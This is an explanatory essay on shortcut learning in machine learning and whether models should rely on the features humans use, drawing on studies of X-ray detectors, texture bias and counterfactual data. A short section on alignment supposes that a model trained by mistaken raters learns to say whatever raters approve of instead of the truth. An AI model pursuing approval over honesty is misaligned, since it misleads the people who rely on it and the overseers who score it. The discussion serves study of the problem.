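# Should Models Learn the Correlations Humans Use? Human-Likeness as a Test of Machine-Learned Shortcuts

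## What is a shortcut, and what does it mean to judge one by human-likeness?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. For example, an image classifier might answer "cow" whenever it detects grass, which works for cows in fields but fails for a cow on a beach. Researchers have found shortcuts in image recognition, language processing, medical diagnosis and hiring software. They often call the correlation behind a shortcut "spurious", which has several meanings in the field. One meaning is that a person doing the same task would not use the correlation. This meaning leads to the human-likeness criterion for judging models, under which a model should use only the correlations that a person would use for the same task.

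The human-likeness standard combines several demands, and one can be justified even if another is not. The standard sounds like common sense because people easily recognize a cow on a beach.

### Which rule did the model learn?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label. Its developer collects correctly labelled examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels. A feature is any property of the input that a model or a person can use to decide on a label, such as a shape, a texture, a word, or a position in the frame. A feature correlates with a label when knowing one changes the odds of the other. The training algorithm favours whatever correlations reduce the error, and the examples don't show which ones the developer intended the model to use.

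*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy problem in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star was in the top right or bottom left, and every training moon was in the top left or bottom right. The stars were also bigger, so they covered more white pixels. Three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels, or check the location. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were placed elsewhere, because it had learned to use location. People typically sort such pictures by shape.

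All of these rules fit the training pictures equally well, so which one the network learned depended on its inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one rule over others that fit the same data. A convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors at every position in the image, could not have learned the location shortcut.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested groups. The widest contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel, which every image does. The second contains the rules that give right answers on the training pictures. Some of these rules amount to memorisation, which engineers call overfitting, and fail on new pictures from the same source. Developers catch them with an in-distribution test, which scores the model on a random part of the data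 set aside before training. The rules that pass this test form the third group. Shape, pixel count and location all pass, and most benchmark leaderboards test no further. Separating them requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data. The innermost group is the intended solution, the rule the developer wanted, which still works on such data. A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails the out-of-distribution one.

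A single out-of-distribution test exposes only the shortcuts it disrupts. Pictures with randomised object sizes defeat the pixel-counting rule but don't affect a rule based on location. A developer therefore needs some idea of both the right rule and the wrong ones before designing the test. Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that nobody can write it down in full for complex tasks, which is why people use machine learning for them. So human expectations help determine which rules count as shortcuts, even before anyone asks whether a rule is human-like.

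### Cows, camels and averages

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels. In the training photographs, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels stand in deserts.

An in-distribution test can favor a rule that relies on the background. Suppose a test set has images of 100 cows and 100 camels, with 90 of the cows on grass and 10 on sand, and 90 of the camels on sand and 10 on grass. A rule that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand gets 180 of the 200 right, or 90%, and it will score about 90% on any new sample with the same mix. If half of each species is on each surface instead, the rule gets 50 cows and 50 camels right, which is 50%, no better than chance. Suppose another rule uses the animal's shape and gets 85% right on any background, missing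 some animals because they are far away or half hidden. The background rule beats the shape rule by 5 points on the in-distribution test but loses by 35 on the balanced one.

Even in the original 200 pictures, the background rule is wrong on all 20 that show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, but its average score hides this. Average scores can hide failures in real systems too. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) describes work by Olawale Salaudeen, Marzyeh Ghassemi and others at MIT, who found that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, while their average scores there still looked good.

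Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it has in the past. They propose finding such correlations by comparing environments. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, the correlation between cows and grass is strong but unstable, so a learner should not rely on it.

One of their examples shows why ordinary training does the opposite. A cause X₁ has variance σ². The outcome is Y = X₁ + noise, where the noise also has variance σ². The outcome has an effect, X₂ = Y + noise, where the noise has variance 1. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is X₁ itself, whatever the value of σ². Given both variables, the least-squares weights are 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. With σ² = 10, the weights are 0.09 on the cause and 0.91 on the effect, because X₂ tracks Y much more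 closely than X₁ does. The weights change whenever σ² changes, and if something outside the system moves X₂, the prediction errors can grow without limit. This matters in medicine because symptoms and treatments are effects of a disease, as X₂ is an effect of Y.

### The chest X-ray case

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe a medical case that recurs in this literature. They gathered 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems and trained networks to detect pneumonia. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached 0.931 on new images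 from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's patient network.

The likely reason is that the two training hospitals had very different patients. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that ranks patients only by hospital scores 0.861 on the pooled test. When the pooled network was tested on one hospital at a time, so that knowing the hospital didn't help, its score dropped to 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images.

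Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. A heatmap of that network's decisions highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Later accounts often present this as a finding about the pneumonia detector instead, as the survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does.

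Another experiment in the same study gives better evidence about pneumonia detectors. The team drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changing only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures have wide margins of error, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict pneumonia. Most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital, so the network did not need a token to do this. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) traces similar sensitivities in newer systems to camera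 settings and JPEG compression, which leave marks that people cannot see.

Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that someone who objects to the pneumonia detector may have any of four complaints: the hospital is not part of the disease, so the feature is irrelevant; the rule does worse at a new hospital, so it does not generalise; a physician would not read an X-ray that way; or a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient. The complaint about physicians is less clear-cut than it looks, because a good doctor does consider how common a disease is among the patients she sees. But she would not work out the hospital from the corner of the film and use that instead of examining the lungs.

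### Four ways to call a correlation spurious

Formal definitions do not settle what makes a feature a shortcut. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, where two things vary together by coincidence or because something else drives both. Ye and colleagues start from that meaning, then extend the word to "non-essential" features such as background and texture, because their link with the label tends to change when the data change. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field still lacks a unified definition of a shortcut feature. They list three in use, none of which mentions people: a feature that fails when the data shift, a feature whose link with the label is not causal, and a feature so brittle that an adversary can exploit it.

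Bell and Wang wanted to know which meaning researchers rely on. They searched the Semantic Scholar database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", found 713 papers, and randomly sampled 200. After screening these and following up frequently cited references, they had 65 papers. They each coded these independently, then compared their results. They applied the resulting codebook to the rest of the search results and added 222 papers, for a total of 287. They grouped what they found into four justifications, which they call pragmatic frames.

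| Frame | A model should use correlations that… | Papers (of 287) | What someone must first decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold on unseen data | 126 (44%) | which unseen data matter |
| Relevance | bear on the task | 104 (36%) | what the task is |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) | what counts as harm |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) | how people do the task |

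A paper can use several frames, so the percentages overlap. Only 12 papers (4%) used an explicitly causal definition, the one in statistics textbooks. The percentages are rough because they depend on how two people read sentences that were often vague.

Human-likeness comes last in the count, but its influence is probably greater than that suggests. When a researcher calls the background of a photograph irrelevant, that judgment often comes from how people see the picture. Bell and Wang discuss an image from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in which an angler holds up a tench. The image's only label is "tench", so the angler counts as background, though the photographer would probably disagree. Generalizability also requires human judgment, because no rule works on every conceivable dataset and a researcher has to decide whether it should carry over to, say, another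 city or another continent.

The frames can also disagree about a single correlation. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night sky rise and fall together because the phase of the moon drives both. A statistician would call this correlation spurious, but a model that predicted tides from moonlight might remain fairly accurate indefinitely. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, about 95% of blond people are women, so models trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender too. Researchers treat this correlation as spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, although Bell and Wang doubt that using gender in this case does much harm. Other correlations, such as those between gender and occupation, are both harmful and stable.

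Zech and colleagues discuss a medical example. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a tube, which shows up on later X-rays. A network may learn to detect the tube, which is an effect of the diagnosis, like X₂ in the equations above. That rule could well generalise across hospitals, because doctors everywhere insert tubes. But it is useless in an emergency department, where the patient who most needs a diagnosis does not have a tube yet. Human-likeness does not settle whether the rule is acceptable, since a radiologist who saw the tube would probably draw the same inference. The rule is unacceptable because it does not serve the purpose of the test, which is to diagnose patients who have not yet been treated.

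### Same answers, same features or same process

The weakest standard of human-likeness requires a model to give the answers people give, ideally with the same mistakes and the same uncertainty. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins et al., 2025) defines behavioural human-likeness this way and distinguishes it from human-level performance, which only requires scoring as well as people do.

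A stronger demand is that the model reach its answers from the features people use. Agreement on ordinary test items cannot establish this, since shape and location gave the same answers about stars and moons until someone moved the objects. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs, then swapped in another patient's radiograph and left the question unchanged. One medical model answered yes every time. A language model that received only the text of the question scored 55.3%, ahead of two systems that also received the image. Four systems did use the radiograph, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same after swaps that should have reversed them. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a small text-only model outscored both leading multimodal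 systems and human radiologists on a chest radiology benchmark.

The swap works because it changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. Experiments that put an object's texture in conflict with its shape use the same logic, and they are the usual way to find out which features a model depends on.

The strongest demand is that a model use the same internal process as humans. Two systems might both rely on shape, one by counting corners and the other by comparing the outline with a stored template. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) draws on the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function from inputs to outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm on the same functional architecture. Taken strictly, weak equivalence covers every possible input,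 so weakly equivalent systems would also respond to the same features. But no real test comes close to covering every input, so features must be tested separately.

Few people expect a model to work by the same process as a brain. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is unlikely to run the same algorithm, and *Process-Constituted Intelligence* does not require it to. Bell and Wang add that such a match would be hard to judge, because without a settled account of the building blocks of human thought, almost any model could count as human-like or as spurious. Researchers usually phrase the human-likeness criterion in terms of the features a model uses. A model can therefore meet it with machinery quite unlike a brain, and a model that scores as well as any person can still fail it by relying on different features.

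### Definition, evidence or predictability

Why should anyone want the features to match? Researchers who use this criterion can be making any of three claims, and often do not say which.

The definitional claim is that using human-like features is what makes a solution the right one. On this view, recognising a cow means doing what people do when they recognise cows, so a model that uses something else has solved a different problem, however well it scores. Geirhos and colleagues come close to this when they object that a rule based on texture alone fails to capture object recognition "as it is understood for human vision". They also concede that matching the human rule is not always the aim, since in medicine one may want to improve on human performance. The claim is most plausible where human judgment is the only standard available, as Ying and colleagues say it is for humour, social appropriateness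 and moral permissibility. They argue that theorem proving and protein structure prediction are different, and that copying human errors in those fields may be counterproductive.

The more modest, evidential claim is that if people rely on a feature, there is some reason to expect it to keep working under new conditions, and if they ignore it, there is some reason to be suspicious of it. A feature is not wrong just because it is foreign to human perception. How much weight this evidence deserves is an empirical question, and good out-of-distribution results can outweigh it.

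On predictability, Ying and colleagues argue that users can more easily form an accurate picture of a system that reasons in human-like ways, and so can better predict what it will do. This could be true even of a model that makes many mistakes, as long as its users would expect them.

Suppose a pneumonia detector relies on a faint pattern no radiologist can see, and performs well at every hospital that tries it. It has learned the wrong solution according to the definitional claim. According to the evidential claim, there was reason to doubt the detector at first, but the hospital results have removed most of that doubt. Its predictability has hardly improved, because a doctor looking at the next X-ray still can't tell whether the detector will get it wrong.

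## Why would human use of a feature count in its favour?

More than one rule always fits the training data. Suppose a learner sees the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) and has to predict y when x is 4. The rule y = x fits all three points and predicts 4. The rule y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also fits them for any number c, because the added term is zero at each point. At x = 4 the added term is 6c, so the rule can predict any number, depending on c. A fourth point at (4, 4) would force c to be 0, but multiplying the added term by (x − 4) gives a new family of curves that fit all four points. Bell and Wang describe the same problem in machine learning, where infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly and the developer has limited control over which one the training algorithm finds.

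More data of the same kind won't settle which rule a model should learn. If cows stand on grass in a thousand photographs, they will mostly stand on grass in a million, and Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts. We need something other than the data to favour one rule over the rest, and the human-likeness criterion uses human practice.

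### Tasks that people define

Some tasks have no standard of correctness apart from human judgment. A film review is positive if readers take it as praise. A developer who cannot write down a rule for praise can still ask readers whether a review is positive. If a model counts the word "romantic" as praise and readers do not, the model is wrong.

Even here, where people define the task, human judgment determines which answers are correct, not which features a model should use. A model that agreed with readers on every possible review would make no mistakes, whatever features it used. But a developer can check only a finite number of reviews, and a model that uses the same features as readers will probably go on agreeing with them on the rest. Human-like features therefore matter mainly as evidence of how the model will perform on untested cases.

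In other tasks, people's judgments are only a proxy for a fact. Radiologists may label the X-rays that train a pneumonia detector, but whether a patient has pneumonia does not depend on what radiologists think. A model that copied the human rule exactly would also copy its mistakes, so Geirhos and colleagues sensibly make an exception for medicine and for safety-critical systems generally. Object recognition is a mixed case. Whether an animal is a cow is a biological fact, but whether a toy cow counts is up to the people who want the photographs labelled.

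### Green, grue and evolution

Long before anyone trained a neural network, philosophers worried that different rules can fit the same evidence. The best-known version of this problem is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", which Buckner (2020) applies to machine learning in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*.

Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date t, say 1 January 2100, and blue from then on. Every emerald that anyone has examined was green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. But each one was also grue at the time, because t had not yet arrived. The same evidence therefore fits the claim that all emeralds are grue, which implies that they will be blue from 2100. Nobody expects them to turn blue, but it is hard to say why the evidence supports the first claim and not the second.

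Goodman argued that whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words the speaker starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make it a trick word. He defined a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue before t and green from then on. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue before t and bleen from then on", and could object to it on the same grounds.

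The emeralds examined so far are like a training set. The grue rule passes every in-distribution test, and only an emerald observed after t could show that the rule is wrong.

Goodman called predicates "projectible" if people can safely extend them to new cases, as they can with "green", but the label doesn't explain why this is safe. He concluded that the only advantage of "green" is its entrenchment, meaning that people have long used it to classify things and justify predictions. As Buckner points out, that history might be an accident. If entrenchment were the only reason to favour human features, a developer who preferred them would merely be preferring what people are used to.

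In *Natural Kinds*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) connected the riddle to people's "innate flair" for natural kinds, meaning groupings that reflect how the world is organised. He thought natural selection had shaped this sense of similarity. Creatures that saw green things as alike made useful predictions about them, and so were more likely to survive and reproduce. On this account, people find some features obvious because those features helped their ancestors predict the world.

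This gives a reason to trust human categories, though contrary evidence can override it. This reason would not satisfy a determined sceptic, because natural selection has also operated only before t, so an animal that sorted the world by grue would have eaten the same fruit and left as many descendants. Buckner acknowledges that Quine's reply helps only people who already accept evolutionary biology, which depends on induction.

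Developers have a more ordinary worry than grue, which is whether a rule learned from cows in fields will work on a beach. Our ancestors had to recognise animals on grass, sand and snow, in bad light and half hidden by trees. A feature that kept working in all those conditions has passed something like the comparison of environments that Arjovsky and colleagues recommend for algorithms. This is good evidence for using shape to recognise animals, but it is little evidence about which features to use in chest X-rays, because our ancestors never had to read them.

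Selection also suits a species to its own way of life. Rats see colour poorly, but in an experiment that Geirhos and colleagues recount, they seemed to tell subtle colours apart in a maze because they could smell the paint. Rats, like humans, have an evolved sense of similarity, and theirs led them to a shortcut.

Quine didn't think people should keep the categories they were born with. In a passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes science as moving away from the "animal sense of similarity" towards standards based on theory. Biologists class whales with mammals, for example, even though whales look like fish. He also didn't show that unnatural predicates fail, and Buckner uses this gap to ask whether science should rely on predictive features that people cannot perceive.

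### Asking people for the missing cause

People also know things that a dataset leaves out. In the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a cause and an effect of the outcome both predicted it, and ordinary training favoured the effect. Someone who knew that one column recorded a risk factor and the other a symptom could have told them apart at once.

In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) built a training method on this kind of knowledge. Their motivating example is a model that predicts heart disease from obesity. This works in the general population but may fail at a clinic for former smokers, because smokers are often underweight but still at high risk. If the records do not mention smoking, an algorithm cannot adjust for it, but a person who reads about a thin patient with heart disease might guess that the patient smokes.

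The method assumes that p(y | x, c), the probability of the label y given the features x and the missing variable c, is the same in training and in use, and that only the mix of x and c changes. The researchers show paid online workers each training example with its label and ask what else might explain the label. They convert the written answers into vectors, so that similar explanations lie close together, and use these as a rough version of c. They then train the model to minimise its highest loss on any group of examples with similar features and explanations that makes up at least a set share of the data, rather than its average loss on all examples. The finished model takes only x as input, so new cases need no annotation.

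One test used 4,000 images of handwritten digits. The team rotated about a tenth of the training images and partly covered another tenth, then tested the model on images that were all upside down. Workers saw each training image with its label and answered an open question about how it had been transformed. Accuracy was 43% with ordinary training, 48% with the workers' answers and 52% with the true transformations, so the workers' answers provided more than half of the gain that the true transformations did. Accuracy fell to 42% when the team shuffled the answers among the images, which suggests that the content of the answers mattered. But the researchers had already supplied part of the answer by asking about transformations.

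In a less artificial test, the task was to predict from police data whether a stop in New York led to an arrest, using details such as the officer's reasons for the stop. The training stops were 80% from Manhattan and 20% from Brooklyn, while the test stops were all from Brooklyn. The workers' explanations raised accuracy from 60.5% to 62%.

Few workers would have guessed that location was the missing variable, and their explanations mentioned things like drug dealing or racism. Srivastava and colleagues argue that these explanations still carried information about location. A separate model identified the borough 61.3% of the time from the recorded features, and 64.8% of the time when it also had the words of the explanations. However, the workers knew whether each person had been arrested, and adding that fact to the features instead of the explanations gave 65.9%. The explanations may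 therefore have revealed little about the borough beyond what the arrest outcome did.

### Editing the text until the label changes

People can mark the part of an image that matters. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) lists methods that use hand-drawn boxes and outlines, or records of where people look, to steer a classifier towards the object. Marking what matters in a text is harder, so Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to rewrite the text instead.

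Workers edited film reviews to make positive ones negative or negative ones positive. They had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

The method depends on which words the workers leave unchanged. In the original reviews, "horror" went with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones, so simple classifiers gave weight to both words. A worker who rewrites a bad review of a horror film to make it favourable has no reason to remove "horror". The combined data then contain the word once under each label, so it no longer predicts the label. The worker doesn't have to list the spurious features or even notice them.

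A linear classifier trained on about 1,700 original reviews classified 80% of original test reviews correctly but only 51% of edited ones, about chance. Training on both versions raised its accuracy to 83.7% on original reviews and 87.3% on edited ones. The gain on edited reviews might only reflect patterns in how the workers edit, so results on other material are more informative. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts, and compared training on edited data with training on the same amount of original data. The edits helped in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For BERT, an early language model from Google, accuracy on the Amazon reviews rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

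The method did worse on natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) found that models trained on 8,300 examples from the edited dataset, including the originals, did no better on sentence pairs from a wider range of sources than models trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. They did beat models trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one.

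Joshi and He (2021) explain why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose the premise describes a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating pizza. The hypothesis "the two children are eating something" follows from it. An editor creates a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Because "two" then appears under both labels, just as "horror" did in the film reviews, the model learns to ignore it. But the number matters, because "the three children are eating something" would also contradict the premise. The model learns to treat any cause that the editor leaves unchanged as spurious.

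Joshi and He calculated how much harm this can do in a linear model. The causal features have mean μ for one label and −μ for the other, all variances are 1, and the causal and spurious features are equally informative, each set having a mean vector of length 1. If the edits change every causal feature by the right amount, the model learns to ignore the spurious ones. If they change only some, let μ₁ be the part of μ that belongs to the edited features. Whenever ‖μ₁‖² is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77, the model does worse on data without the spurious correlation than it would have done with no edits. This includes edits that cover two-thirds of the causal signal.

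Real models behaved similarly. A model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79% on new examples of that kind but 55% on edits that changed a negation. A model trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 69% on the negation edits. Accuracy on unfamiliar data rose as Joshi and He included more kinds of edit, even when the total number of examples stayed the same. Even with the full range of edits, training on edited examples beat training on ordinary data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples.

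The editors also had a habit of adding "not", an easy way to create a contradiction, and negation words went with contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original. On examples designed to expose this shortcut, models trained on the edits scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for models trained on ordinary data. Huang and colleagues had found the same weakness.

The verbs the editors changed did affect the label. The editors' knowledge of causes was correct but incomplete, and the training method treated it as complete. Different people also notice different things. When two workers edited the same film review, the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter. Several edits of each text would cover more causes, but each edit took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

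Language models can now write such edits cheaply. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generated looser rewrites with more varied wording, which beat human-made edits in some tests of sentiment classification. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a system that finds the word pairs most strongly tied to one label, has a language model write examples that use the same words under another label, and has other language models check the results.

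Researchers have also applied the idea to reward models, which learn from human preferences and score another model's outputs during training. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) lists the quality of the machine-written edits among the method's limitations. The argument for editing was that people know which features are causal, but here a language model identifies those features, based on what it has learned largely from human writing. If the model misidentifies a feature, the edits will probably reflect the same mistake.

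### Would shared biases lead to shared goals?

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, also face the problem that more than one rule can fit the same examples. A model in training sees a finite number of instructions carried out well, and many goals would produce that behaviour. People can generalise from very few examples. A child who learns not to hit her brother usually understands that she shouldn't kick him either. Her inductive biases lead her to that conclusion, so some researchers hope that a model with similar biases would extend instructions and values to new situations as a person would.

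Critics reply that people and capable models must already share most of their inductive biases. Both learn from limited experience of the same world, and no learner could do that well without some preference for simple rules. That preference is enough to reject the curve with the extra term from the start of this section, but it doesn't help a learner choose between competing goals that are both simple.

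Suppose human raters score a model's answers and usually give true answers high marks. The model might learn to tell the truth or to say whatever the raters will approve of. Both goals are simple, and they lead to different answers only when the raters are mistaken. If the raters make mistakes during training, pursuing the second goal earns higher scores. A model could share nearly all of a person's biases and still differ on the one that determines which of these goals it learns.

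A learner's experience matters as well as its inductive biases. Children learn values from affection, punishment and life among other people, while a language model learns from text and scores. People presumably have much the same biases, but only some grow up honest. A model might also predict exactly how a person would extend an instruction without having any goal of acting that way.

The hope may still be justified for the biases that influence which goals a model learns. But classifying pictures as people do is little evidence that a model has those biases, because an honest model and an approval-seeking one could recognise a cow in the same way.

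## How is human-likeness measured, and how far do people agree with each other?

A person and a model can give the same answers while using different features, so researchers test for human-likeness in two ways. One is to alter pictures so that a feature misleads or disappears, and see whether the answers change. The other is to check whether people and models get the same pictures wrong. Both methods compare the model with people, and some influential results come from experiments with only four to ten people each.

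### The cat with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects by their shape, as many researchers then assumed. The first tests removed texture by using black silhouettes and line drawings, and people recognised these much better than the networks did. But the networks were trained on photographs, so they may have done worse because the pictures were unfamiliar. The team needed fairly natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture indicated different objects, called cue conflicts.

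They made these pictures with style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture using the surface patterns of another. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, and the textures from 48 pictures of things like elephant skin or masses of bottles. All four networks in the study had classified every source picture correctly. One of the 1,280 combinations was a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71% for the original cat photograph, but gave "Indian elephant" 64% for the combination.

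Ten people saw each picture for about a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise to limit further processing. They then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons, such as a cat, a car or a clock. They were told that there was no right answer. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. Another ten people were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but they still showed a substantial preference for shape.

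These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. The experiment still became the standard way to measure a model's "shape bias", and researchers often cited it as proof that CNNs classify by texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out three flaws in the design. First, the textures included other features, such as colours and pieces of outline. When the algorithm covered a boat with a texture made of chairs, it also transferred some of the chairs' structure. Second, the texture filled the background as well as the object, so it took up far more of the picture than the shape did. Third, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. The people told to go by texture used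 the same kind of response screen, so their answers don't rule this out.

*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) provides direct evidence for the second flaw. Its experiment turned the backgrounds of the cue-conflict pictures white and then gradually restored them. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background returned, and it also rose with the size of the object. Doubling an object's width and height doubles the length of the outline that defines its shape but quadruples the surface that texture fills.

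Burgert and colleagues also object to what the test measures. A cue-conflict test shows which feature a model follows when two features indicate different classes, but the model may need the other feature more on ordinary pictures. For example, a network might follow texture whenever it conflicts with shape, yet classify ordinary pictures nearly as well when texture is removed.

### Taking one feature away

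Burgert and colleagues removed features one at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 pictures from each of 16 categories. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles. To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, they used a 6-by-6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and they removed colour by converting the pictures to grey.

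Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any picture, so nobody could recognise a shuffled dog from having seen the intact one. The viewing times were the same as in the cue-conflict experiment, but people chose from a list of category names instead of icons, and they could click "not clear". The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals, for people and five of the networks.

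| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT (trained on images and text) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

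The standard ResNet50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when texture was removed, but almost three-quarters when the small tiles were shuffled. Each tile still had its texture, so a network that classified mainly by texture should have lost much less. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mostly on local shape. CLIP, a model that learns by matching images with text, came closest to people in every column except colour, where EfficientNet was marginally closer.

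The comparison between 80% and 28% is less fair than it looks, because the alterations were not equally strong. By the team's own measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, whereas the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced the network's performance more. Shuffling also creates straight seams between tiles, which don't occur in photographs, so it has a problem similar to that of line drawings. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that modern training methods often deliberately damage pictures in ways that resemble shuffling, so some of the better networks may have done well because they were trained on similar images.

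The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A standard CNN may well label a picture "elephant" when elephant skin covers all of it, and still rely on small pieces of outline to recognise an ordinary cat. Both studies also found a large difference between people and the standard network. The newer study undermines the idea that this difference comes from a built-in bias toward texture, since a ResNet50 with the same architecture but a better training recipe kept more than twice as much accuracy on the shuffled tiles as the standard network did.

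The features that a network needs also depend on its task. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on medical and satellite images, the medical networks generally depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none, and the satellite networks more on texture. That makes sense, because a field or a residential district seen from above is a pattern with no characteristic outline. So a preference for shape, which seems natural for cats and cars, would be a poor standard for classifying farmland.

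### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

Two observers who are each right 90% of the time will agree on most pictures, whatever features they use. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore proposed a score called error consistency, which subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. It uses only whether each observer was right or wrong on each picture:

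κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the share of pictures that both observers got right or both got wrong. The expected agreement is how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent, which is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. A κ of 1 means that they erred on exactly the same pictures, 0 means that their errors overlapped only as much as expected by chance, and a negative κ means that they overlapped less than that.

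Suppose a person gets 90% of 200 pictures right and a model gets 80%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.74. If they actually agree on 170 pictures, or 85%, then κ = (0.85 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), which is about 0.42. They share 15 mistakes, compared with the 4 expected by chance.

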